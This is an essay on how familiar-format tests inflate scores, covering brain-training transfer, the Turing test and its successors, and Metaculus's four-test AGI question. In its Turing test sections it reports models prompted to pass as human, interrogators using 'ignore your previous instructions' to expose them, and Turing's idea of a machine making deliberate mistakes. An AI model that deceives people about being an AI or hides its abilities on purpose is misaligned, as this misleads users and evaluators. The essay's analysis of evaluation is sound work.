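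The other is coaching, which targets incidental features of the questions. One of New York's seventh-grade standards was to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10⁴. In four of the five questions on it over four years, pupils had to pick the largest of four such numbers. They could do this by choosing the largest of the small raised numbers and, if those tied, the larger number in front, without knowing what either meant. Koretz also mentions a commercial preparation book that advised pupils to memorise the most common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5, which would not help them with a triangle that had other sides.

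Coaching of this kind is possible because tests are predictable. Basing new questions on old ones is cheaper than inventing them from scratch, and it makes scores easier to compare from year to year. Teachers and parents also complain when a test is unpredictable. Koretz argues that testing agencies, by concentrating on precision, have produced precise but misleading estimates of what pupils have learned.

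### Hiding the second test inside the first

Running a separate comparison test is expensive, and pupils may not take it seriously. In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed placing the comparison inside the main test. Most questions would follow the usual patterns, and a few "audit items" would cover the same knowledge in a form pupils had not practised. Pupils would answer both in the same sitting and with the same effort. If they did much better on the usual questions than on the audit items, that would suggest their scores were inflated.

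Testers can measure the whole of the inflation only if they include audit items from the start, before anyone has begun drilling, and put both kinds of question on the same scale. But a test's predictable patterns may take two or three years to become clear, and audit items added later can show only that scores are more inflated in some schools than in others. A test of normal length also has room for only a few audit items, so the result for a single school is unreliable. Koretz reports that early trials detected some inflation and found differences between types of school, but he regards the method as largely untried. It is still unclear how unusual an audit item can be before it starts to measure something else.

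The economist Derek Neal has proposed two separate tests. One would change in content and format each year and serve only to rank schools and teachers. The other would stay stable and track pupils' progress, with nothing at stake for teachers. Koretz points out that this would roughly double testing time, and that the two tests would have to cover similar material, so drilling for one could still affect the other.

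### Brain training

Schools drilled for a particular test, whereas brain training is meant to improve the underlying ability. If it does, scores should also rise on tests that look nothing like the exercises. Most research has been on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds while using it. People with better working memory also tend to be better at fluid reasoning. If better memory causes better reasoning, training memory should improve reasoning.

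In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who practised an exercise called dual n-back got better at a different task, matrix puzzles. In dual n-back, a square appears at one position after another on a screen while a voice reads out letters, and the player has to say whether the position or the letter matches the one from a certain number of steps earlier. The number of steps goes up as the player improves. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) describes four groups that trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, for about 25 minutes a day, and took the puzzles before and after. Each had a control group that took the puzzles twice without training in between. Training accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in later reasoning scores, and longer training went with larger gains.

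The control groups also took the puzzles twice, so the ordinary gain from retesting could not explain the difference. But people who have trained for weeks may expect to do better and try harder, while a control group that has done nothing has no reason to expect improvement. David Moody objected in 2009 that most of the groups had ten minutes for a reasoning test designed to take 45. Few people would have got far into the hardest puzzles, which come last.

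Later studies added active control groups, who trained just as hard at something else. Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, gave young adults 20 sessions of either dual n-back or an exercise in tracking moving objects, and compared both groups with people who did no training. Each trained group improved a lot at its own exercise and was still better at it six months later. Neither improved on anything else measured, including fluid reasoning and other tests of working memory. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, had 57 adults aged 30 to 60 train for five weeks on either dual n-back or mental speed exercises. The study found no improvement in working memory, speed or fluid reasoning.

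Reviewers disagreed for several years about what the studies showed overall. *Working Memory Training in Schizophrenia and Healthy Populations* (2014) presents the favourable view that dual n-back improves memory and other abilities. Au and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults and found an average gain in fluid reasoning of 0.24 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed a wider range of working-memory training, using 145 comparisons from 87 publications. People improved on other memory tasks, but when the control group had also trained at something, there was no convincing gain in reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

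Defenders of the training reasonably replied that if expectations caused the gains, active control groups should improve more than control groups that do nothing, and Au and colleagues found that the two improved by about the same amount. Jaeggi's group also argued that training works only for people who get substantially better at the exercise, so averaging over everyone hides the benefit. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found no sign of this, since studies with larger improvements in working memory did not show larger improvements in other abilities.

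Later reviews support the sceptics. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of working-memory training, video games, music, chess and other programmes. After adjusting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found that the average far transfer was zero, and they found no sign that some programmes worked better than others. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive Training* (2023), repeat that conclusion and recommend that researchers concentrate on near transfer instead. A small benefit for some people is hard to rule out, but 15 years of trials have produced no good evidence of a substantial one.

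As with chess, skill at a working-memory task is a sign of wider ability mainly in people who have not practised the task. After 20 sessions of dual n-back, a high score on it is mostly a result of the practice.

### Other reasons for a drop on the second test

Paired testing detects preparation that helps on one test and not on the other. To allow for any difference in difficulty, researchers can subtract the drop found in a comparable group that has prepared for neither test. If F is the average score on the familiar test and U the average on the unfamiliar one, then

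preparation effect = (F − U among prepared people) − (F − U among unprepared people)

Suppose that prepared pupils average 70 on the familiar test and 50 on the other, while unprepared pupils average 52 and 47. The prepared pupils drop by 20 points. The unprepared pupils drop by 5, which reflects the difference in difficulty, so the estimated preparation effect is the remaining 15. Koretz and colleagues used the same logic when they adjusted their results with the help of two other districts, as do studies that give language models a second version of a familiar exam.

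The estimate will be too low if the preparation also helped on the second test. Scores on two tests with the same format can both be inflated and show no gap, as the second version of Test B suggests. Making the tests less alike reduces this problem, but the second test may then cover different content. If teachers taught the topics on the first test properly and neglected the others, the formula will count some real learning as inflation.

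Scores on two tests can change at different rates even when nobody is drilling for either. In the 1970s, when much less depended on the results, Iowa pupils' scores on one standard test fell nearly twice as fast as the same cohorts' scores on another test a year later. Koretz says that such differences are usually modest when the stakes are low. So a large enough gap between tests with similar aims is still likely to reflect inflation, but a small gap is hard to interpret.

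What a drop means also depends on what the score was supposed to show. Koretz compares questions about the volume of a box. In Massachusetts, tenth-graders were given the formula and usually had to apply it to a full box. Sixth-graders in Singapore had to know the formula and use it to compare partly filled containers of different sizes. A pupil who can answer the Massachusetts question but not the Singapore one may have a valid score, if it is only meant to show that the pupil can put numbers into a formula. An employer would be wrong to take the same score as evidence that the pupil can work with volumes.

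The second test also stops being useful once people start preparing for it. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, Test B was the unfamiliar test in 1987. Three years later, the median school's mathematics score on Test B was six months higher, but the same schools were back at the national average on the test they had stopped practising for.

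## The Turing test and the proposals to replace it with several tests

Teachers in that district could prepare pupils for Test B because its format stayed the same from year to year, but a conversation has no fixed format or list of questions. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines through conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing called this the imitation game, and people now call it the Turing test. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and proposed asking instead whether a machine could do well in the game.

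### The case for a single conversation

Turing's main argument for the game is that question and answer can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Deep Blue, a chess computer, could have answered only the last. One conversation can therefore serve as a whole battery of tests, with the interrogator choosing the contents along the way.

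The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. Turing compares the game to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question is an adjacent task that the examiner invents after hearing the last answer, so programmers cannot write a routine for it beforehand. A good answer to such a question is therefore much stronger evidence than a good answer to one that everybody expects.

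Turing accepted that the game might be unfair to machines. Slow, inaccurate arithmetic would soon expose a person pretending to be a computer, and a machine might think in its own way and still fail to imitate a person. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass. He offered the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one.

The argument is strong, but it relies on interrogators using their freedom to ask about anything. Turing also assumed that a machine's best strategy would be to answer as a person naturally would, and thought it unlikely that any other strategy would make much difference. Later contests gave reasons to doubt both assumptions.

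### The Loebner contests and Eugene Goostman

The first public contest, for a prize founded by Hugh Loebner, took place in Boston on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who was one of the referees, analysed it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so they restricted it. The judges, members of the public with no special knowledge of computers, had to keep to a single topic chosen by each contestant and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Turing's version was hard to prepare for because judges could raise any topic and ask trick questions, and these rules prevented both.

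Six programs and two people took part, and each of the ten judges had about seven minutes with each of them. Joseph Weintraub won with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It often repeated a judge's words with the pronouns swapped, and its nonsense could pass for whimsy. Five judges classed it as human. The other five programs fooled a judge only three times in 50 attempts. One or two of the errors may be due to the rules, which told judges that at least two of the contestants were people. Three judges took a woman who was a Shakespeare expert for a computer, at least one of them because the judge thought no human would know so much.

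At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have identified his own program as a machine. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, a tactic the rules did not allow.

Shieber calls Weintraub's strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program from the early 1970s that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its conversations could not tell it from real patients, because they expected such patients to give irrelevant replies. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum replied with a spoof, a model of a patient who never responds. He pointed out that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

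Later contests no longer limited conversations to a single topic, but programmers kept inventing characters. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the winning program in 1997 expressed strong views on a couple whom President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. It narrowly beat a program that posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

The best-known use of a character came in June 2014, when the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass the Turing test. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in knowledge. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reports that 30 judges held five-minute typed conversations, and that a program would pass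 if judges mistook it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time. Goostman fooled ten judges, or 33 per cent, which was the minimum needed to pass.

The 30 per cent rule comes from a misreading. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He was forecasting progress and didn't say that a machine which fooled 30 per cent of people would be intelligent. He suggested a different standard, whether interrogators would be wrong about the machine as often as when they had to tell a man from a woman.

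A few direct questions were enough to reveal the weaknesses that Goostman's persona helped hide. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, the program answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and changed the subject.

### GPT-4.5 and the persona prompt

Language models can hold a much better conversation than Goostman could. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a simplified test with one conversation at a time. Participants took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s.

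The same researchers then ran Turing's version, with a person and a machine side by side. They released the results in 2025, and the journal version appeared as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The participants were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator talked to the human and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen in half of its games.

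Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a persona prompt, telling them to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The prompt for models without the persona still said that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included the instructions given to the human players and some recent news.

| Machine | Persona prompt | Games won, students | Games won, online participants | All five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
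|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | – | – | 59% |

Jones and Bergen replicated the study in fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants, using GPT-5 with the same persona because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute games and still could not reliably pick out the person. The result therefore doesn't depend on the five-minute limit, although no one in the study talked for an hour or was required to have expert knowledge.

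The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model better at reasoning or learning, so a large part of the score must reflect something else. Jones and Bergen had also chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, which is preparation for the format. They reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. This is a good defence of the claim that the models can pass for people, but a weaker defence of the test as a measure of intelligence. The low scores are just as misleading as the high ones. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, which follows a short script, even though only GPT-4o can write software.

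Jones and Bergen have a better argument against the idea that the models won by simple tricks. In each game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person, which would take more than a few typing errors. But only the machine had been coached. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

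The interrogators also made little use of the freedom that Turing's argument relies on. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. One of the best reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

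### Harder versions of the same test

Some researchers think the remedy is a better Turing test. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) object that Jones and Bergen's participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, received no bonus for correct answers and took no quiz on the rules. They also find it suspicious that so many people failed to recognise ELIZA as a machine.

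The study compared two versions of the test using the same model with a humanlike persona. In the simple version, people chatted with the model for two minutes and then judged whether it was human. 18 out of 41 correctly identified it as an AI. In the other version, interrogators talked to the model and a person side by side for five minutes, and both the interrogator and the other person earned a bonus if the interrogator got it right. 22 out of 31 identified the AI. The rise from 44 to 71 per cent shows that the set-up matters, but not which of the changes mattered. The samples are small, and the model, Llama 3.2 1B, is much smaller than the ones that passed Jones and Bergen's test.

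Interrogators have also done well in other set-ups. Rahimov and colleagues cite a study with no time limit in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97 per cent of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats told humans from AI systems with 72 per cent accuracy, perhaps partly because the AI systems' messages were more than three times as long. These studies used different models and prompts, so they don't contradict Jones and Bergen, but they show that "passed the Turing test" means little without the rules, the judges and the prompt.

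A longer test with motivated experts would come closer to what Turing had in mind, and passing it would be much better evidence of general intelligence. It would still reward a machine for hiding what it can do. Turing expected this, and wrote that a machine would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, the respondent takes 30 seconds to answer a sum and is wrong by 100.

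### The Austin workshop

Goostman's win prompted others to look for a replacement for the Turing test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed that a machine should watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that he and two AI researchers, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso, first tried to find a single new test. They soon gave up, reasoning that there can't be one ultimate test of intelligence, just as there is no single test of athletic prowess. In January 2015 they brought about 50 researchers together in Austin, Texas, and the group settled on a competition with several events.

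The comparison with athletics is more convincing for machines than for people, because people's mental abilities correlate. Turing might have answered that a conversation already tests many abilities. But a conversation doesn't test perception or physical action. One of the Austin proposals would test both by having robots follow instructions to build structures from a pile of parts.

Another proposal was to give machines ordinary school examinations. A system called Aristo averaged 75 per cent on fourth-grade science questions it had not seen before, but only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams. School examinations are cheap and plentiful, but Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that a machine that scores as well as a person on such a test can't necessarily do what that person can.

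### The I-athlon and the switch system

The most detailed plan for a competition came from IBM. *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) models its competition on the decathlon, in which athletes compete in ten events and the highest total score wins. Campbell was the Deep Blue engineer who said that his machine only played chess. The plan lists about 20 abilities that events could test, including planning, translation, reasoning under uncertainty and understanding video. In one event, a system would put the shuffled frames of a video back in order. In another, it would control a body in a virtual world and might lose one of its sensors halfway through.

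Software would generate and score the tests. Given the same starting number, it would produce the same test, so researchers could repeat a result or compare two systems fairly. Each event would have five levels, four based on how well people do and a fifth for performance beyond the human range. A formula would combine the levels into one score, which would matter more than success in any single event.

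Adams and colleagues worried that a developer could win with a "switch system" that picks the right narrow program for each event, like the "big switch" that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe. To discourage this, Adams and colleagues proposed testing a few abilities together in each event and suggested that the result of one event might serve as the input for another.

Combining abilities helps only if developers don't know which combinations are coming. Twenty abilities give 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, too many to write a separate program for each. But if the organisers publish ten fixed events, a developer needs only ten programs, however many abilities each event involves. Automatically generating new questions prevents contamination, but developers can still practise the format.

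The total score is another weakness. Under a simple average, a system at level five in half of the events and level one in the rest would tie with a system at level three in all of them, even though the first could be a handful of excellent narrow programs. The plan allows some events to count for more than others, but publishing the separate scores or setting a minimum for each event would address the problem more directly.

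### The Winograd Schema Challenge

One event from the Austin list, the Winograd Schema Challenge, did take place. In it, a system has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to in a short sentence. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer, wrote this example in 1971. The challenge's designers expected a system to need common sense to get such questions right.

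Each schema has two versions that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a system that always links "they" with councilmen gets one right and the other wrong. Searching the internet for the answer doesn't help much. Four systems competed in 2016, answering 60 questions. The best got 58 per cent, a little better than guessing and far below the pass mark of 90 per cent.

Language models later solved Winograd schemas, but that did not settle whether they had common sense, let alone general intelligence. The format was fixed and public, and there were never many schemas because good ones are hard to write. Changing one word in a schema is a good check against a crude shortcut, but it does not test whether a system can use the same knowledge in another kind of task. A forecasting question that requires one system to pass four tests includes both Winograd schemas and the Turing test.

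### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

The I-athlon kept machines from memorising the questions but left the format predictable. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Ng returned to Turing's idea of an interrogator who is free to choose what to ask. His "Turing-AGI Test", described in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), replaces the conversation with work. A judge designs a job lasting several days that someone could do on a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. For example, the test-taker might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. Neither the machine nor the human knows beforehand what the job will be.

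Ng wants the secrecy because developers end up tuning their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly. His test also removes the reward for deception, since the machine is not judged on whether it seems human. A persona like Goostman's would not help it deal with a customer's complaint. Because the job begins with training, the test also covers the ability to learn, which most conversations with a chatbot do not.

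Keeping the job secret does not guarantee that it will be unfamiliar to the system. Call-centre work is an obvious thing for a company to train a system to do, and a judge who chose it would be giving that system a test it had prepared for. A careful judge would have to look for jobs that no developer is likely to have thought of, or give several very different ones, which would turn the single test into a battery of tests.

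The method is also hard to repeat. Once a judge has used a job, developers can prepare for it, so the next system needs a new one, which may be easier or harder. If one system passes as a call-centre operator and another fails as a bookkeeper, nobody can say which is more capable. Judges could avoid this problem by giving the same job to several systems and several skilled people at the same time, and comparing each system with the people. But a single job yields little information. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 60 jobs for each system to distinguish one that succeeds at 90 per cent of such jobs from one that succeeds at 70 per cent, and every job lasts days and needs people to do it too.

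Ng suggests running the test as a competition but reports no trial. He writes that it would be good if every system failed, because that would reduce the hype about AGI. A failure would need checking as well, since an otherwise capable system might fail because it could not operate the video-call software.

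## A forecasting question that requires one system to pass four tests

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions into a single forecast, when one AI system would pass all four of a set of tests. The tests cover conversation, the meaning of sentences, mathematics and a video game. About 1,800 people have answered. The question names the tests years in advance, whereas Andrew Ng's test keeps the task secret until the system starts work.

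*Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the appeal of this list. Passing the four tests is easier than matching people at everything, but a system would need "some kind of impressive general intelligence" to succeed in such different areas. Whether that is right depends on how the system managed to pass the tests.

### The tests and their thresholds

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question's full text. Metaculus also has a harder companion question about the first "general" AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on a prediction market, includes part of its text.

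| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Consistently pass a Turing test at the standard set for the Loebner contest's silver prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust Winograd-type test, such as WinoGrande | At least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average |
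| Mathematics or coding | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section (600 points in 2016), working from images of the pages | 90% of the interview-level problems in a coding benchmark, with one attempt at each |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

The Loebner contest offered its silver prize for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, but no program ever won it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game, an explorer collects keys and avoids traps in an underground pyramid. The game is notoriously hard for programs that learn by trial and error because a player has to do many things right before scoring any points.

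The weaker question describes all its tasks as easy for "a typical college-educated human". That overstates how easy they are, since one task requires a 75th-percentile score, which by definition about three-quarters of students don't reach. The harder question describes its tasks only as ones that at least some humans can complete.

The knowledge test in the harder question avoids the weakness of the I-athlon's total score, since a system that averages 90 per cent still fails if it scores 60 per cent in law. Both questions also avoid this weakness across their four tests, because a system has to pass all of them.

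### The "unified" clause

Both questions require a "single unified software system", because a developer could otherwise pass all four tests by putting four separate programs in one package, like the switch systems that worried the I-athlon's designers. Under the weaker question, for example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd question, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. This is meant to exclude systems "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tasks, not to test introspection separately.

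These examples are weaker than their purpose requires. A developer could connect a language model to a program specialised for *Montezuma's Revenge* and let the model watch the screen. The model could then describe the explorer, the key and the rooms visited, even though the other program chose every move. A judge who heard only the commentary could not detect this. Inspecting how the system works would help, as would giving it a different game, which the specialised program could not play.

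Language models can now write software, which makes the clause harder to apply. Suppose a model that had never seen the game wrote its own program to explore the rooms and improved it over 100 hours. The program would be as specialised as one supplied by engineers, but the system would have produced it by working out how to do an unfamiliar task. Detterman made a similar distinction in his challenge to Watson, between algorithms that programmers add for a task and what the computer organises for itself. On that view, only the model's own program should count, but the clause does not mention this case.

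If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. Nobody has to run the tests, because a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could pass them is enough. This saves work, but it gives outsiders little chance to check the system for specialised parts.

### The limit on SAT practice

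The copy of the question that circulated in 2023 also limits preparation for the SAT by requiring that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. It allows other mathematics problems if they are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams.

Under this rule, a system may study algebra from textbooks, but it may not work through hundreds of SAT papers and learn the exam's patterns, such as which topics come up and what the wrong options tend to look like. In principle, a limit on past papers also guards against that familiarity, which a new set of questions does not.

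Language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which almost certainly include far more than ten SAT exams. The question also specifies an exam from about 2015 to 2020, so a model may well have seen the exact exam it is given. Developers rarely publish enough detail about their training data for anyone to count the exams in it, and they have little reason to remove them. A trader commenting on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, another prediction market, bet that nobody would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". According to another comment, that market's author decided to use expert consensus instead of the strict criteria.

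A system could therefore be excellent at mathematics and still fail because of what was in its training data. The failure would mean that its SAT score was poor evidence of its ability, not that it lacked the ability. A tester could get better evidence by setting equally hard problems in an unfamiliar format.

The other tests have looser limits. Nothing restricts the number of Winograd questions in the training data. The 100-hour limit applies only to *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a developer could first train the system on very similar games for any length of time. A language model's training data may also include walkthroughs that describe every room.

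### Which tests have AI systems passed?

Most of the progress has come from language models. Andy Matuschak, a researcher and software designer, wrote in about 2023 that he was "pretty confident" a specially tuned GPT-4 could pass the first three tests. Based on its performance on short intellectual tasks, he considered GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", even though it had not met Metaculus's requirements. His prediction about tuning is informed opinion, not a test result, and tuning a model for these tests would make a pass weaker evidence.

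The Winograd and SAT thresholds are no longer much of an obstacle. Language models have solved the Winograd schemas that every entrant failed in 2016, and current models can easily score 600 on the SAT mathematics section. The remaining dispute about the SAT is over the training clause.

The Turing test is harder to judge. Models with a humanlike persona passed for people in Jones and Bergen's games, but most interrogators were not trying very hard to identify the machine, and the Metaculus question does not specify how often a system must win to pass "reliably". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the system fail. A determined judge could, for example, ask for something that commercial models are trained to refuse, and a stiff reply about safety policies would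 reveal the machine, however intelligent it was.

*Montezuma's Revenge* has been the clearest obstacle for language models. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) gave GPT-4o screenshots and a list of available actions. The model correctly identified the key as the object to fetch, but it could not carry out the moves and scored zero. It did better in *Gravitar*, a space shooter, where it chose to fire at an enemy and immediately earned 250 points.

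Newer models can play some Atari games. *AtariBench* (2026) compared nine models on 20 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, while a program that chose actions at random was consistently near the bottom. But each run lasted only 30 seconds, far too short to show whether a model could learn to get through 24 rooms.

Specialised programs get much further. *TopoExplore* (2026) tested two of them, TopoExplore and the older Go-Explore, which keeps a record of promising places, returns to them and explores from there. TopoExplore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 60 per cent of runs, and Go-Explore in 62 per cent. At 60 frames a second, the 100 hours that Metaculus allows come to 21.6 million frames. The median successful run took about twice as many, 43 million for TopoExplore and 42 million for Go-Explore. Even a faster version of either program would not satisfy the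 question on its own, because neither can hold a conversation or do the SAT.

So the programs that explore the pyramid are very different systems from the models that handle the other three tests. Metaculus still listed the question as open in mid-2026, and no single system had been accepted as meeting all four requirements.

### What the forecasts measure

In early 2020, forecasters expected the first weakly general system in about 2051. By February 2021 the forecast was 2036, and The Decoder later reported a forecast of January 2026. No system had qualified by that date. In late October 2025 the forecast was October 2027. It later slipped to June 2028, then moved earlier again.

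In a mid-2026 Metaculus listing, the forecast for the easier question was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The forecast for the harder question was June 2033 in October 2025, September 2032 in a March 2026 copy held by Longterm Wiki, and 8 November 2030 by mid-2026.

These dates are an uncertain guide to when AI will become generally intelligent. Some forecasters may be predicting their own idea of AGI and paying little attention to the question's exact criteria. Those who follow the criteria have to predict how strictly the judges will apply the SAT clause and whether a developer will bother to qualify. A very capable system could arrive years before anybody shows that it can play *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could also pass all four tests and still be unable to do most office jobs, because none of the tests requires it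 to manage a long project.

### What extra tests add

A requirement to pass four tests sounds much stronger than a requirement to pass one. The statistical argument for using more tasks is sound, but it depends on how the tester chooses them. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model M as its average performance over a pool of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

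Here f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q gives the probability of drawing each task from the pool. Testers cannot give the model every task, so they draw a sample and use the average score as an estimate. Dhar and colleagues show that if the draws are random and independent, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. The error with four tasks is about half the error with one, and with a hundred tasks it is about a tenth.

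The error has two parts. A system may have drawn tasks that happen to suit it, and within each task it may have met questions that happen to suit it. With n tasks and m questions in each, the typical error of the average is

√(σ_T²/n + σ_W²/(nm))

where σ_T is the spread of the system's true scores across tasks and σ_W is the average spread due to questions within a task. More tasks reduce both parts, whereas more questions per task reduce only the second. Dhar and colleagues go further and give a formula in which the whole error shrinks with √(nm). That does not follow from their proof, which treats the two parts separately, and it would imply that enough chess problems could show how well a system writes letters.

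Suppose a system averages 70 per cent across the pool of tasks, but its true score on a single task typically differs from that average by 30 percentage points. A test of one task with 50 questions has a typical error of about 30.4 points. Using 1,000 questions reduces the error only to 30.0 points, while testing four tasks with 50 questions each reduces it to 15.2.

If a system must pass all four tasks drawn at random from a pool, one that can pass half the tasks in the pool has a one-in-sixteen chance of succeeding, while one that can pass nine-tenths of them has about a two-in-three chance. Four surprise tasks would therefore help considerably to distinguish fairly narrow systems from broad ones.

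### Why a published list is different

The question's author chose the four Metaculus tests rather than drawing them at random, and developers have been able to read the list since 2020. If developers prepare for the tests, passing all four may show only that they had time to work on each.

Adding tests does not remove this kind of error, because preparation shifts every score in the same direction. In the example above, suppose that preparation adds 20 points to the system's score on every published task but does not improve its performance elsewhere. The average score on the published tasks will then be 20 points too high, however many there are. Combined with the sampling error, which shrinks by the square-root rule, this gives a typical error of about 25 points for four tasks and just over 20 for a hundred.

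Dhar and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary engineer who assumes that handball and badminton are the only sports that matter. The engineer's robot excels at both and fails at polo. The story shows why success on a fixed list of tasks need not extend to the next one, but the result is invented, so it isn't evidence that real systems behave this way.

The four tests are also less varied than they look. The Turing test and Winograd questions both depend on language, and the SAT includes problems written in words. Progress in language models helped with all three, while the game remained difficult. When one advance raises several scores, those tests provide less independent information than their number suggests.

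A random draw requires a pool, and nobody has a complete list of intellectual tasks or an agreed way to weight them. One tester might include hundreds of programming tasks and a few about dealing with people, while another might do the reverse. The square-root rule can be used to estimate how well a sample represents the tester's pool, but someone still has to judge whether the pool represents general intelligence.

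Publishing a list is still useful, because forecasters need to know what they are predicting and fixed criteria make it harder for judges to move the threshold after seeing the result. Publication also does not prove that anyone has prepared for the tests, and few companies have much reason to train a language model specifically for *Montezuma's Revenge*. If a model that had never practised the game or anything like it explored all 24 rooms within the limit, that would be good evidence of an ability to learn, even though the test had been public for years.

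### A yearly event with new tasks

In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Metaculus also said that it was "strongly considering" an annual event to test the most general AI systems available. The organisers would change the tasks every year and would not reveal them to developers in advance. Metaculus said it wanted to measure what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, a system's ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developer.

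The result would measure how general each system was, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Metaculus wanted the scale to distinguish even between the weakly general systems of the day, and hoped the results would show each system's strengths and limitations. Forecasters would get new questions every year and find out within twelve months how well they had done, which would help them learn from their mistakes. Metaculus asked for ideas in the post and planned to consult AI researchers before publishing a final plan.

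As with Ng's secret jobs, changing the tasks would make scores hard to compare from year to year unless people took the same tests.

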